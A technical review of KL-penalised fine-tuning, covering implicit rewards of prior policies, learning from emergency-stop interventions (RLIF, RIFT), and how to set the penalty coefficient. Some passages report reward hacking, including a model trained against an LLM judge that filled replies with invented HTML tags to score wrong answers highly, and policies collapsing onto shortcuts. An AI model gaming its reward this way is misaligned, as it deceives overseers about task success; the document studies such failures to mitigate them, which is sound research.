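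The Ant result is the strongest evidence against the equivalence. Wang and colleagues set β equal to the entropy weight used to train the prior, so in theory the KL penalty should have produced a policy optimised for both rewards. Instead, the old task's reward fell from 4,581 to 369, while a policy trained on both rewards kept 3,543. With an entropy weight of 0.0001, a soft-optimal policy would make an action e^100 times less likely if its soft Q-value were 0.01 lower. The trained policy used the same spread of actions in every state, so it could hardly have captured such small differences in value.

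The comparison does not show that two coefficients are necessary, because Wang and colleagues ran the KL version at only one value of β per robot. The version with separate coefficients weighted the log-prior 100 times as heavily as the KL version did on Ant, 10 times as heavily on Hopper and about 1.3 times as heavily on HalfCheetah. A larger β might have closed much of the gap with a single coefficient.

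### Every policy has an implicit reward

The derivation began by supposing that the prior was optimal for some reward. Cao and colleagues prove that this is true of any policy that gives every action some probability. Choose any function v of the state, and the policy is soft-optimal, with entropy weight α, for the reward

α·ln π0(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)].

Setting v to zero gives the implicit reward α·ln π0. The prior is optimal under this reward because the reward is defined by the prior's own behaviour. The same construction works for a novice's policy, a saboteur's or one drawn at random, so the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence of what anyone wanted.

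The imitated pilots crashed on 40% of flights and hovered on 10%. If we treat each flight as a single choice with α = 1, their implicit reward is 1.39 higher for crashing than for hovering, although presumably none of them meant to crash. The supervisor's −1 outweighs this advantage at β = 0.5, where it shrinks to 0.69. Above β = 0.72, the learner crashes more often than it hovers.

The formula assigns higher reward to more frequent behaviour, so it cannot distinguish a mistake from a preference. It also cannot recover how strong a preference is, because doubling both r0 and α leaves the policy unchanged. A demonstrator who has strong preferences but acts noisily can therefore look the same as one who has weaker preferences and acts less noisily.

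How well the log-prior works as a reward also depends on whether the prior makes worse mistakes less often. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that some policies reveal which action is best but not how much worse the others are. Examples are a policy that always takes the best action and one that usually does so but sometimes picks at random. If the second policy were the prior, the log-prior would penalise a slightly clumsy manoeuvre as much as a disastrous one.

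The freedom to choose v is less of a problem. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls all the rewards that fit a policy "compatible" and adds a criterion to select one. With a KL penalty, this choice is unnecessary, because the terms in v cancel over a flight and every compatible reward leads to the same fine-tuned policy. This holds only while the environment and the discount stay the same. If the craft's engines change, the old state values no longer cancel, and adding the log-prior may favour a different policy from adding r0.

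Work on language models sometimes claims more than the mathematics supports. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) correctly states only that a language model can be seen as an optimal soft Q-function "under some reward". *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and concludes that pre-training builds a reward that captures the logical consistency of the data. Its proof equates two training objectives, but the equation would also hold for a model trained on inconsistent text. Any claim about the quality of the implicit reward requires the premise that the training text comes from near-optimal experts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states this premise when it describes a similar result.

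Whether a particular prior carries useful information therefore has to be tested. Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior only to avoid emergency stops, so its implicit reward repeated the fine-tuning reward. The prior succeeded at the task nearly half the time, and fine-tuning it on the same stops barely changed that rate. Li and colleagues' driving agents, by contrast, retained most of a goal that the method was never given.

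Even a prior that passes such a test may fail after fine-tuning, because the new policy visits different states. Li and colleagues note that the prior must indicate good behaviour in the states the new policy visits, not only in those the demonstrations covered. In unfamiliar states, ln π0 is whatever the network extrapolates, but the learner still receives it as reward. Li and colleagues suggest writing the obvious parts of the old task, such as avoiding collisions, into the new reward, and finding priors that cover a wider range of behaviour.

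## Feedback that rules out but does not direct

An emergency stop marks a behaviour as unacceptable without showing what would have been better. Pronovost and colleagues study how much a learner can get from this signal alone and what a prior policy adds to it. The first version of their paper, *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, describes one robot about to hit a wall, another that has taken a wrong path, and a third that is stuck. A supervisor who mainly wants to prevent damage may stop only the first, so a robot can avoid every stop and still be lost or stuck.

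### Treating every intervention as a penalty

The simplest use of such feedback is to train the learner to avoid it. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a reward of −1 to the step that led to an intervention and 0 to every other step, then run ordinary reinforcement learning. They do this because people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who brakes just before a collision is right to intervene, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment. A car that learns to avoid interventions has to stay out of such situations.

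In the RLIF simulations, the supervisor uses a value function to compare its own action with the learner's. It takes over for a few steps with a probability of about 0.95 if its own action is better by more than a threshold δ, and about 0.05 otherwise. In one test, on a simulated two-legged walker, the supervisor's own control scored only about 20% of the reference level. RLIF reached 103%, while methods that imitate the supervisor's corrections reached at most 20%. RLIF reached only 19% when the interventions came at random times, and 34% when the supervisor judged actions with a value function learned from poor data. The useful information was therefore in the timing of the interventions, and RLIF depended much more on the supervisor's judgement than on its skill.

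Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is the supervisor's own shortfall plus

δε / (1 − γ),

where ε is roughly the share of time in which the learner's action differs from the supervisor's. With γ at 0.99, a threshold of 1 and disagreement a fifth of the time, the extra term is 20 units of reward. Small losses can add up like this because the supervisor judges one action at a time. With a threshold of 1, a learner that loses 0.9 points at every step never triggers an intervention, yet it loses 180 points over 200 steps.

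The same paper shows that the set of policies that avoid interventions grows as the threshold rises. RLIF gives all of these policies the same reward, so it cannot choose well among them.

### The face of behaviours that avoid stops

To describe what a supervisor leaves open, Pronovost and colleagues represent each policy by its occupancy measure μ, the share of discounted time the policy spends in each state-action pair. A hovering lander, for example, spends most of its time high up with an engine firing. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) explains that this representation is convenient because a policy's value is a weighted sum in terms of μ, Σ μ(s,a)·r(s,a), up to a constant factor. The value depends on the policy's action probabilities in a more complicated way, because early actions change which states come later.

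Not every set of shares is possible, since a craft cannot spend time near the ground without first descending. For every state s, the shares must satisfy

Σ μ(s,a) = (1 − γ)·d(s) + γ·Σ P(s|s′,a′)·μ(s′,a′).

The left sum is over the actions a available in s, and the right sum is over all pairs of earlier state and action. The probability of starting in s is d(s), and P is the probability that the earlier pair leads to s. Under this equation, the time spent in a state equals the time that flows into it. Together with the rule that no share is negative, these equations define a polytope, a solid with flat sides, usually in many dimensions. Each point in it corresponds to exactly one policy on the states that the policy can reach, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. Dividing a pair's share by the total share of its state gives the probability of the action in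 that state.

Let φ(s,a) be the probability that the supervisor presses the button. The stop rate, Σ μ(s,a)·φ(s,a), is also a weighted sum of the shares, so the points of the polytope that minimise it form a face, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger flat part. A learner that minimises stops ends up somewhere on this face. If some policy avoids stops completely, the face contains every occupancy measure that gives no time to pairs where the supervisor might press the button.

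If we treat a whole lander flight as one choice between landing, hovering and crashing, the polytope is a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always produces the same outcome, and the other points are mixtures of these policies. A supervisor who stops only crashes confines the learner to the edge between landing and hovering, but never indicates which of the two is better.

How much this matters depends on how widely the true reward varies along the face, and Pronovost and colleagues define the informativeness of the feedback by this spread. Suppose landing has a true reward of 1 and hovering has 0. The best and worst points on the edge then differ by 1, so the stops are not very informative. If the supervisor also stopped any craft that stayed up too long, only the landing corner would remain and the spread would be 0.

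By this definition, feedback can be informative even when it leaves many behaviours open. A face that contained a thousand equally good ways of landing would have no spread. The spread also depends on what the designer wants. If the designer cares only about getting through the flight without damage, landing and hovering are equally good, and the original supervisor's stops already specify the whole task.

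### What the penalty selects

Every learning algorithm ends at or near some point on the face, so in effect it includes a rule for choosing among the behaviours that avoid stops. With plain reward maximisation, the choice depends on the starting point and on chance. An entropy bonus selects the most random policy on the face, and a KL penalty selects the one closest to the prior.

As β goes to 0, the optimum approaches the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the prior among those that avoid stops, as it does with a single choice. It matches that policy exactly only in the limit. The optimum moves toward it because the penalty for a stop stays the same while any reduction in divergence counts for less.

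The earlier expansion of the penalty showed that minimising that divergence is the same as maximising ln π0 plus entropy. This gives the paper's main theorem, that as β goes to 0, the penalty acts as the reward ln π0, with an entropy bonus, on the behaviours the supervisor has not ruled out.

The theorem needs the closest policy to be unique. The ln π0 term is linear in the occupancy measure. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) proves that the remaining term, the negative entropy of the actions given the state, is convex. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* describes it as strictly convex, which means it has only one lowest point. Convergence to the limit can be fast. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, for the entropy bonus, the lost reward shrinks exponentially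 as the coefficient goes to 0.

With several decisions in a row, the closest policy is not simply the prior with the forbidden actions deleted. Suppose the imitated pilots approach the pad on 80% of flights and stay high on the rest. After approaching, they brake half the time and drop half the time, and the supervisor stops every drop. Ignoring wind and discounting, the options are:

| Flight | Prior | Prior with "drop" deleted | Limit of the KL penalty |
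|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and brake | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Approach and drop | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay high | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| KL from prior | 0 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Deleting the drop forces the craft to brake on every approach, although the pilots braked on only half of theirs. Each approach adds ln 2 (0.69) nats of divergence, so the learner can reduce its divergence by approaching less often. In the limit, it lands twice as often as it stays high, as the pilots did. It stays high on a larger share of flights than the pilots did because they often failed to brake. If they had braked on only one approach in four, it would stay high on half of its flights.

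A policy that hovers on a third of its flights can still be useful, depending on how people run it. Pronovost and colleagues train with randomly sampled actions, then test each policy by always taking its most typical action. In this example, the craft would always approach and then brake, so it would land on every flight. The prior needs to favour landing only slightly for this to work, but the same method would turn a slight preference for hovering into permanent hovering.

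### No selector suits every task

Pronovost and colleagues prove that no selector is best for every possible true reward. Given the policy a selector picks and any other policy on the same face, the true reward could be positive for the states and actions that the second policy visits more often and negative for those it visits less often. The second policy is better under this reward. Adding a large penalty for everything the supervisor stops does not affect the comparison, since neither policy triggers a stop. The same stops are therefore compatible with a task on which the selector picks the worse of the two policies.

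For example, the craft might be meant to carry a camera and stay in the air. The supervisor would still stop dangerous descents, but a prior that imitates landing pilots would favour landing. An entropy bonus would do better, and so would a learner that avoids stops by staying away from the ground. The case for the KL penalty therefore assumes that the designer wants behaviour close to the prior's, which the stops cannot confirm.

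When feedback is informative, the choice of selector hardly matters. If the true reward varies by at most 0.05 across the face, any two selectors differ by at most 0.05 in true reward, so a prior can add very little. This also explains how Luo and colleagues could do well without a KL penalty when their supervisors objected to small mistakes.

### What the method guarantees

Let N(π) be the expected discounted number of stops under a policy. The fine-tuned policy π̂ maximises −N(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π0), so its score is at least as high as that of the prior, which pays no penalty. It follows that

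N(π̂) + β·KL(π̂ ‖ π0) ≤ N(π0).

Because the divergence is never negative, the fine-tuned policy cannot have more stops than the prior, and any movement away from the prior must reduce stops by enough to offset the divergence penalty. This holds for every prior and every supervisor if training finds the optimum. The guarantee covers only the intervention rate, and the paper's bound on task reward requires further conditions.

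The task reward can fall even when the supervisor never stops the best behaviour. Suppose a prior policy lands softly on 10% of flights, lands firmly on 60% and hovers on 30%. A soft landing earns a task reward of 1, a firm landing earns 0.9 because it leaves the craft undamaged, and hovering earns 0. A cautious supervisor stops the firm landings. As β goes to 0, the learner lands softly on 25% of flights and hovers on 75%. The supervisor no longer stops any flights, but the average task reward has dropped from 0.64 to 0.25.

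The first version of the paper gives a different kind of result, which concerns how closely the learner resembles an expert. It measures resemblance by KL(π* ‖ π̂), averaged over the states that the expert policy π* visits. This has the opposite direction from the penalty, so it is large when the learner rarely does what the expert does. Pronovost and colleagues treat the learner's policy as optimal for some implicit reward, with entropy weight α, and calculate what happens when the reward for a single pair of state and action changes slightly. The rate of change in the divergence is

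[μ_learner(s,a) − μ_expert(s,a)] / α.

If the learner spends 30% of its time in some state-action pair and the expert only 10%, lowering the reward there brings the learner closer to the expert. Summed over all the pairs that a supervisor penalises, this effect equals the learner's stop rate minus the expert's, divided by α. By this measure, a small penalty for stops therefore helps whenever the supervisor would stop the learner more often than the expert. Stops at random times don't meet this condition because they affect the learner and the expert equally. A supervisor who stopped the robot whenever it was about to finish would push the learner away from the expert.

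This condition is easy to meet, but it guarantees less than it seems to. In the example with firm landings, the learner comes closer to an expert who always lands softly, because its share of soft landings rises from 10% to 25%, but the measure does not reflect that the other flights got worse. The calculation also holds only when the stop penalty is small relative to β, so it does not cover the limit in which β goes to 0, where the theorem about selection applies.

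### From the objective to a working algorithm

Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT) implements the penalised objective. The learner starts as a copy of the prior policy and runs under supervision. At each step, the algorithm records the state, the action, the next state and the reward of −1 or 0. If the supervisor stops the learner, the run ends. Once the algorithm has enough records, it updates the policy with residual Q-learning, using the prior's log-probabilities in place of the unknown task reward. The cycle repeats until stops are rare enough. RIFT does not need a model of the supervisor or any corrective actions.

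Pronovost and colleagues' baseline sets β to 0, which removes the penalty for leaving the prior and makes the objective the same as in RLIF. The baseline still starts from the same prior. Luo and colleagues' own RLIF system also had a starting set of demonstrations, a supervisor who could take control, and a learning algorithm designed to mix old and new data. The comparison shows the effect of the penalty when the only feedback is a stop, but does not rank the two full systems.

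The first practical problem is how to treat the end of a run. Learning algorithms normally count no reward after a terminal state, so if a stop is terminal, the learner loses 1 point plus everything it would have earned afterwards. Pronovost and colleagues tried this with no reward for stops, so the learner should have stayed at the prior. It learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore treat a stop as a truncation, where recording ends but the algorithm still adds the estimated value of the next state. This changes the target for the value estimate from −1 to −1 + γV(s′).

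They attribute the collapse to the rewards a learner forfeits when a run ends early. Under an exact KL penalty, the learner would forfeit nothing, because copying the prior incurs zero penalty regardless of the run's length. But their implementation is based on soft actor-critic, and the published settings adjust its entropy weight automatically. The equivalence with the KL penalty requires that weight to equal β. When the weight differs from β, staying in the air can have a value of its own, and the learner was probably optimising for that value.

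A second problem comes at the start of training, when the policy is already competent but the critic, the network that estimates value, is untrained. Its estimates would push the policy in arbitrary directions and could erase what the policy took from the prior. Pronovost and colleagues freeze the policy while the critic learns, for the first 200,000 of 2.5 million steps on the lander and the first 400,000 on the other robots. For the lander, they chose the length of the freeze by training with no new reward and checking that performance held steady.

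The prior's probabilities caused the most serious trouble. For continuous controls, soft actor-critic draws an action from a Gaussian and then squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. This can pile up probability near the ends, so the most probable action may differ from the policy's typical action in tests. Training with these log-probabilities could destroy a good policy even without any new reward, and did so on Half Cheetah even after the policy had stayed frozen for a million steps.

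RIFT therefore replaces the prior with a Gaussian that is centred on the prior's typical action a0 and has a fixed standard deviation σ of 0.05. The prior's contribution to the reward becomes

β·ln π0(a|s) ≈ −(β / 2σ²)·‖a − a0‖² + constant,

which is a charge for the squared distance between the learner's action and the prior's. Training became much more stable, but the stand-in discards much of the information that the theory uses. It has the same width in every state, so it cannot represent a prior that is sure of itself near the ground and unsure higher up. Nor can it represent two good alternatives with a bad one between them, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. What remains is the prior's typical action in each state and a preference for staying near it.

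The stand-in also makes the coefficient hard to interpret. Dividing the usual setting of β = 0.001 by 2σ² gives a penalty of 0.2 per unit of squared distance, so the pull toward the prior is stronger than such a small β suggests. With γ at 0.99, a lander that differs from the prior by 0.22 on one control at every step loses about 1 point in total, as much as it would for an immediate stop. The experiments therefore test a fairly strong pull toward the prior's actions and do not directly test the theorem about vanishing β.

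### Results with simulated supervisors

Pronovost and colleagues first trained an expert on the task's real reward and used it to simulate the supervisor. This supervisor pressed the button when the learner's action was worse than the expert's by more than a threshold, as measured by the expert's value function. Raising the threshold makes the stops rarer and less informative. For the lander, the first version of the paper used thresholds of 1, 3 and 5. The priors came from behaviour cloning on the expert's demonstrations, with varying levels of skill. In the final tests, the policies ran without a supervisor. A lander flight counted as a success if it scored at least 200 on the simulator's scale, which rewards a proper landing.

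In one set of tests, RIFT succeeded on 99% of lander flights and the baseline without a penalty on 62%. When the supervisor reacted 64 steps late, RIFT still reached 99%, while the baseline fell to 2%. The delay breaks the theory's assumption that the chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action. Without a prior, the learner presumably associates the stop with whatever the craft is doing when the supervisor presses the button, such as flying close to the ground, rather than with the mistake 64 steps earlier.

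Two further tests added random errors to the supervisor. In the first, it sometimes stopped a flight without cause (a false alarm). In the second, it sometimes failed to stop a flight at a step where it should have (a missed stop). The table gives average success rates. False-alarm rates are per flight, and missed-stop rates are per step.

| Error rate | False alarms: RLIF | False alarms: RIFT | Missed stops: RLIF | Missed stops: RIFT |
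|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Missed stops hardly affected RIFT. If the supervisor misses a fraction p of them, the average reward for a bad step shrinks from −1 to −(1 − p), which has the same effect on the objective as dividing β by 1 − p. The remaining stops still fall on actual mistakes, and a long bad descent gives the supervisor many chances to react. Even at a 99% miss rate per step, there is a 39% chance of at least one stop in 50 bad steps.

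False alarms do more damage because each one ends a flight before the learner can see what would have followed. They barely change which behaviour scores best, since they fall almost evenly on good and bad steps. When 99% of otherwise good flights end in a false alarm, there are few records of the last part of a landing. Pronovost and colleagues describe RIFT's advantage under extreme false-alarm rates as statistically significant. That is plausible up to 98%, but at 99% the two methods differ by 0.02 and the reported spreads are around 0.2.

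The baseline's scores vary without a clear pattern, with reported spreads of 0.14 to 0.25 in almost every row, as one would expect if chance determined where on the face each run ended. RIFT's spread is 0.03 or less in most rows because the prior directs every run toward the same place.

### Supervisors with simple rules

A supervisor that uses the expert's value function encodes more knowledge of the task than most people could put into a stop button. Pronovost and colleagues therefore also tried explicit rules, such as stopping the craft if it strays too far sideways or descends too fast, with limits based on where the expert never goes. Both methods learned to avoid these stops, but only RIFT completed the task. The baseline stayed away from the ground, and its behaviour under the speed rule varied widely between runs.

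Under the sideways rule, some of RIFT's policies crashed into the ground, which a rule about horizontal position does nothing to prevent. The imitated prior had learned roughly how to land but made mistakes that the rule did not cover, and fine-tuning could correct the prior only where the supervisor objected.

In a stricter test, the speed limit ruled out some or all of the descent speeds that the expert used, so the expert's policy lay outside the face and the learner could not avoid stops by copying it. RIFT learned to approach the pad more slowly than either the expert's demonstrations or the prior. Some policies also circled back and tried again after a failed first attempt, which Pronovost and colleagues had not seen in the expert or the prior. The prior supplied the aim of reaching the pad, and the stops changed how the craft got there. The retries are better evidence for the idea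 of a hidden reward than a high success rate alone, because a learner that only stayed close to familiar actions would have little reason to turn back.

Fine-tuning the earlier prior, which was trained on the stop signal alone, brought no meaningful gain over the baseline, whereas an imitation prior with about the same starting success rate improved substantially. The difference must therefore lie in what the imitation prior had learned beyond avoiding stops, rather than in its starting skill.

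RIFT also did better than both the prior and the baseline on the other two robots, Half Cheetah and Bipedal Walker, even when the baseline learned very little from the stops. But Half Cheetah's intervention rate sometimes stayed high, because a single stop in a long run counts against the whole run. The best value of β differed between tasks and supervisors.

### Human supervisors

The supervisors in these experiments were all simulated, and people may press the button for other reasons. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses real interventions in robot manipulation and finds that people step in when the robot's progress stalls. It concludes that the usual synthetic models of human supervisors have too little basis in real behaviour. A person who stops a robot for making no progress would also stop a lander for hovering. Such feedback would be more informative than a rule against fast descents, so RIFT's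 advantage over plain avoidance might be smaller than in the simulations.

Luo and colleagues' tests with a real robot arm support this. A human operator watched the arm learn to fit a peg into a tight hole and took over when it seemed to be doing badly. With a reward based only on these interventions, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials after about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. The operator's corrections and five starting demonstrations also gave the learner examples of how to proceed, which an emergency stop would not provide.

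Human corrections are imperfect because even expert operators cannot give the best action in every state, as *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) points out. *Q-OIL* reports the same problem in its data. An emergency stop avoids this problem because the supervisor only has to judge the robot's behaviour. Other methods also learn from the moments when the supervisor does not intervene. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, treat a lack of intervention as a sign that the robot's behaviour is good enough, and their method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of a human expert's driving. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, model how interventions come about and use the model to learn from a handful of them. But if the supervisor is content to watch the craft hover, the lack of intervention is as much evidence for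 hovering as for landing.

The amount of supervision required is another obstacle. RIFT's lander experiments ran for 2.5 million steps. At ten decisions a second, the rate of Luo and colleagues' robot arm, a person would have to watch for 69 hours, ready to press the button.

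## Setting the strength of the penalty

The coefficient β is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of divergence from the prior. At β = 0.1, a policy that diverges by 3 nats incurs a penalty of 0.3, so it scores better than the prior only if it raises the reward by more than that. At the best policy for a given β, moving slightly further from the prior would increase the reward by exactly β per nat.

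When β is large, the best policy stays close to the prior. Its divergence from the prior is then roughly the variance of the reward under the prior divided by 2β², so doubling β cuts the divergence to about a quarter. As β approaches 0, the best policy approaches the policy closest to the prior among those with the highest expected reward, so its divergence can level off. In the three-outcome lander example, the divergence never exceeds 0.51 nats for any positive β.

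### Why a good value does not carry over

The best policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, β must also rise tenfold to keep the policy the same. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the prior's outputs. With a β of 0.1, the penalty then subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation of reward for each nat of divergence from the prior.

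Some algorithms rescale rewards during training, which can unintentionally change the effective β. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, samples several replies to each prompt and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO adds the KL penalty as a separate term, without rescaling it. Relative to the original reward, the penalty's coefficient is therefore β times the group's standard deviation. If a correct reply earns 1 and any other earns 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four of eight replies are correct and 0.33 when only one is, so the penalty is a third weaker on the harder prompt. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward before rescaling, which preserves the ratio between them.

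The effect of β also depends on the length of the output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward for a reply usually arrives once, at the end, while the penalty accumulates token by token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, without discounting, the penalties at each step add up to one penalty on the whole sequence. A model that diverges by 0.01 nats per token diverges by 1 nat over 100 tokens and by 100 nats over 10,000. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for the shorter output and 5 for the longer one, which no reward between 0 and 1 could offset. A coefficient tuned on short answers can therefore stop a model from learning anything when its answers are long.

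The same accumulation affects which part of the output changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training that rewards a reply for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. Changing only the few tokens of the final answer incurs a far smaller penalty than changing the reasoning before it. The model can therefore collapse onto one answer while its reasoning changes little.

The same β penalises departures from the prior more heavily when the prior is more certain. Ziegler and colleagues made their prior more certain by dividing the network's raw scores by a temperature below 1. This raises the odds between any two tokens to the power of one over the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, which they used for one of their summarisation tasks, odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1. Reversing the model's preference between those tokens then takes twice as large a reward difference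 at the same β.

The same holds for the Gaussian that Pronovost and colleagues use in place of the prior. Halving its standard deviation σ would quadruple the penalty, so their settings of 0.001 for the lander and 0.01 for the other two robots are hard to interpret without knowing that they used a σ of 0.05.

### Breaking ties and holding back

If the feedback is correct but incomplete, the penalty only has to break ties between behaviours with equal reward. Any positive weight β does this in principle, and increasing β gives up reward for no benefit. If the feedback contains errors, the penalty must also keep the learner away from behaviour that the reward overrates, and a small β may not be enough.

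Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of bad reply by 1 unit and scores all other replies equally. The prior writes the bad kind once in 1,000 replies. The penalised optimum multiplies its odds by exp(1/β), with these results:

| β | Share of bad replies |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

The bad reply becomes the most common one when β falls below 0.145, which is the size of the reward error divided by the logarithm of the prior odds against the reply. A safe β therefore depends on how large the reward's errors are and how rarely the prior produces the outputs they favour, and a designer seldom knows either. The penalty would also hold back an equally rare reply that deserved its higher score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the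 damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations on school mathematics problems. In one set of runs, a fixed rule checked the final answer and its format. In the other, a small language model was given the right answer and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The table shows test accuracy for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

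| Reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Without a penalty, training against the judge produced replies full of unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores for wrong answers. The larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. A KL penalty prevented most of this damage. When the rule was the reward, the penalty didn't help, and it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight percentage points. That model started at 3%, so it had to move a long way from the prior to do well.

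### The coefficient test with emergency stops

Pronovost and colleagues measured how carefully a designer has to choose β when the only feedback is an emergency stop. RIFT performed close to its best over one to two orders of magnitude of β, and it matched or beat the baseline without a penalty over a much wider range. They conclude that a value within a factor of ten of the best one is probably enough.

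The test with missed stops supports this. Missing 99% of stops is equivalent to increasing β a hundredfold, and it barely lowered RIFT's success rate.

For a given prior, the best β shrank as the stops became more informative and the choice among the remaining behaviours mattered less. The penalty still pulls the learner toward the prior's mistakes even when it brings little benefit.

In practice β has to be large enough for the learner to detect the penalty in noisy data, although in theory any positive value would do. In the three-outcome example with β = 0.001, keeping the pilots' ratio of landings to hovers and hovering half the time differed by only 0.0003 units of reward. If both policies still trigger stops on 10% of flights, the reward of a single flight has a standard deviation of 0.3, and a learner comparing them needs about two million flights with each policy to shrink the random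 error in the comparison to 0.0003. At β = 0.1 the gap is a hundred times larger, and about 200 flights with each policy are enough. The amount of data needed grows as 1/β², which quantifies the warning by Pronovost and colleagues that a very small coefficient may need far more data. More data may not help if the network that estimates value has a systematic error larger than the gap.

A β that is too large does less harm here, because the optimum never has more stops than the prior, whatever β is. By contrast, Pronovost and colleagues show that a large entropy bonus can increase the number of stops, since it pushes the policy toward random actions.

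### Fixed values, targets and schedules

The simplest approach is to use a fixed β throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarisation, with β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. One reason is that training stops before it reaches the optimum. In a test with a known reward, after two million samples, their policies earned clearly less than the best possible reward at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap.

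For their style tasks, they therefore fixed the divergence and let β vary. The target was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. After each measurement, a controller updates β by

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1·e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

If the target KL is 10 nats and the measured KL is 15, the relative error is 0.5. The limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double, so one noisy measurement cannot change the penalty abruptly.

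A KL target does not depend on the scale of the reward, because the controller adjusts β until it produces the chosen divergence. But a target works poorly when the feedback is correct but incomplete. The best policy in the lander example never gets further than 0.51 nats from the prior, so a controller with a target of 1 nat would keep lowering β toward zero. The penalty would become too weak to break ties, and the policy could reach the 1-nat target by drifting toward hovering.

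In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert traces adaptive coefficients to an early version of PPO, which doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Lambert says most developers have since returned to a small fixed β or, for many tasks with automatic checking, dropped the KL penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues test another approach, "reference resets", which replace the prior with the current policy at a fixed interval of training steps. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies its prior by exp(r/β), up to rescaling. After i rounds the result is π0·exp(i·r/β), which is the optimum for the original prior with a coefficient of β/i, so resets act like a schedule that lowers β in steps.

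Resets did better in practice than this equivalence predicts. On a summarisation task, a separate reward model compared each system's summaries with reference summaries. Resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62% to 78%, and no fixed β matched them. They helped two of the other three models and made no real difference to the third. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets leads to policies whose reward changes little when the network's weights change slightly, and that the reward model is more accurate for such policies. On a second task, which used general instructions, resets were no better than an ordinary penalty for two of three model sizes.

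*ARMOR* (2026) reports a less favourable result for continued training, where the best model so far served as the prior. A β of 1 penalised useful changes as much as any others. A weaker penalty still let the policy collapse onto a few shortcuts, because the prior already used them and using them more often added little divergence.

### Penalising or stopping early

A designer could also omit the penalty and stop training once the policy has moved far enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared the two. To avoid the cost of human judgements, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled pairs of replies, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and PPO trained policies on the proxies' scores. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square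 root of the KL divergence, the curve was close to

gold score = d · (a − b·ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The formula puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a proxy with fewer errors, and hence a smaller b, allows the policy to move further before quality declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

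Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to other training settings.

An idealised calculation shows why early stopping and a KL penalty might produce similar policies. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every output by exp(ηr), where r is the output's reward and η is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Without a penalty, the policy after t steps is proportional to π0·exp(ηt·r), which is the penalised optimum at β = 1/(ηt). Stopping at different times would then produce the same policies as choosing different values of β. Real networks do not follow this rule exactly, because a change that favours one output also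 affects others, and samples are noisy.

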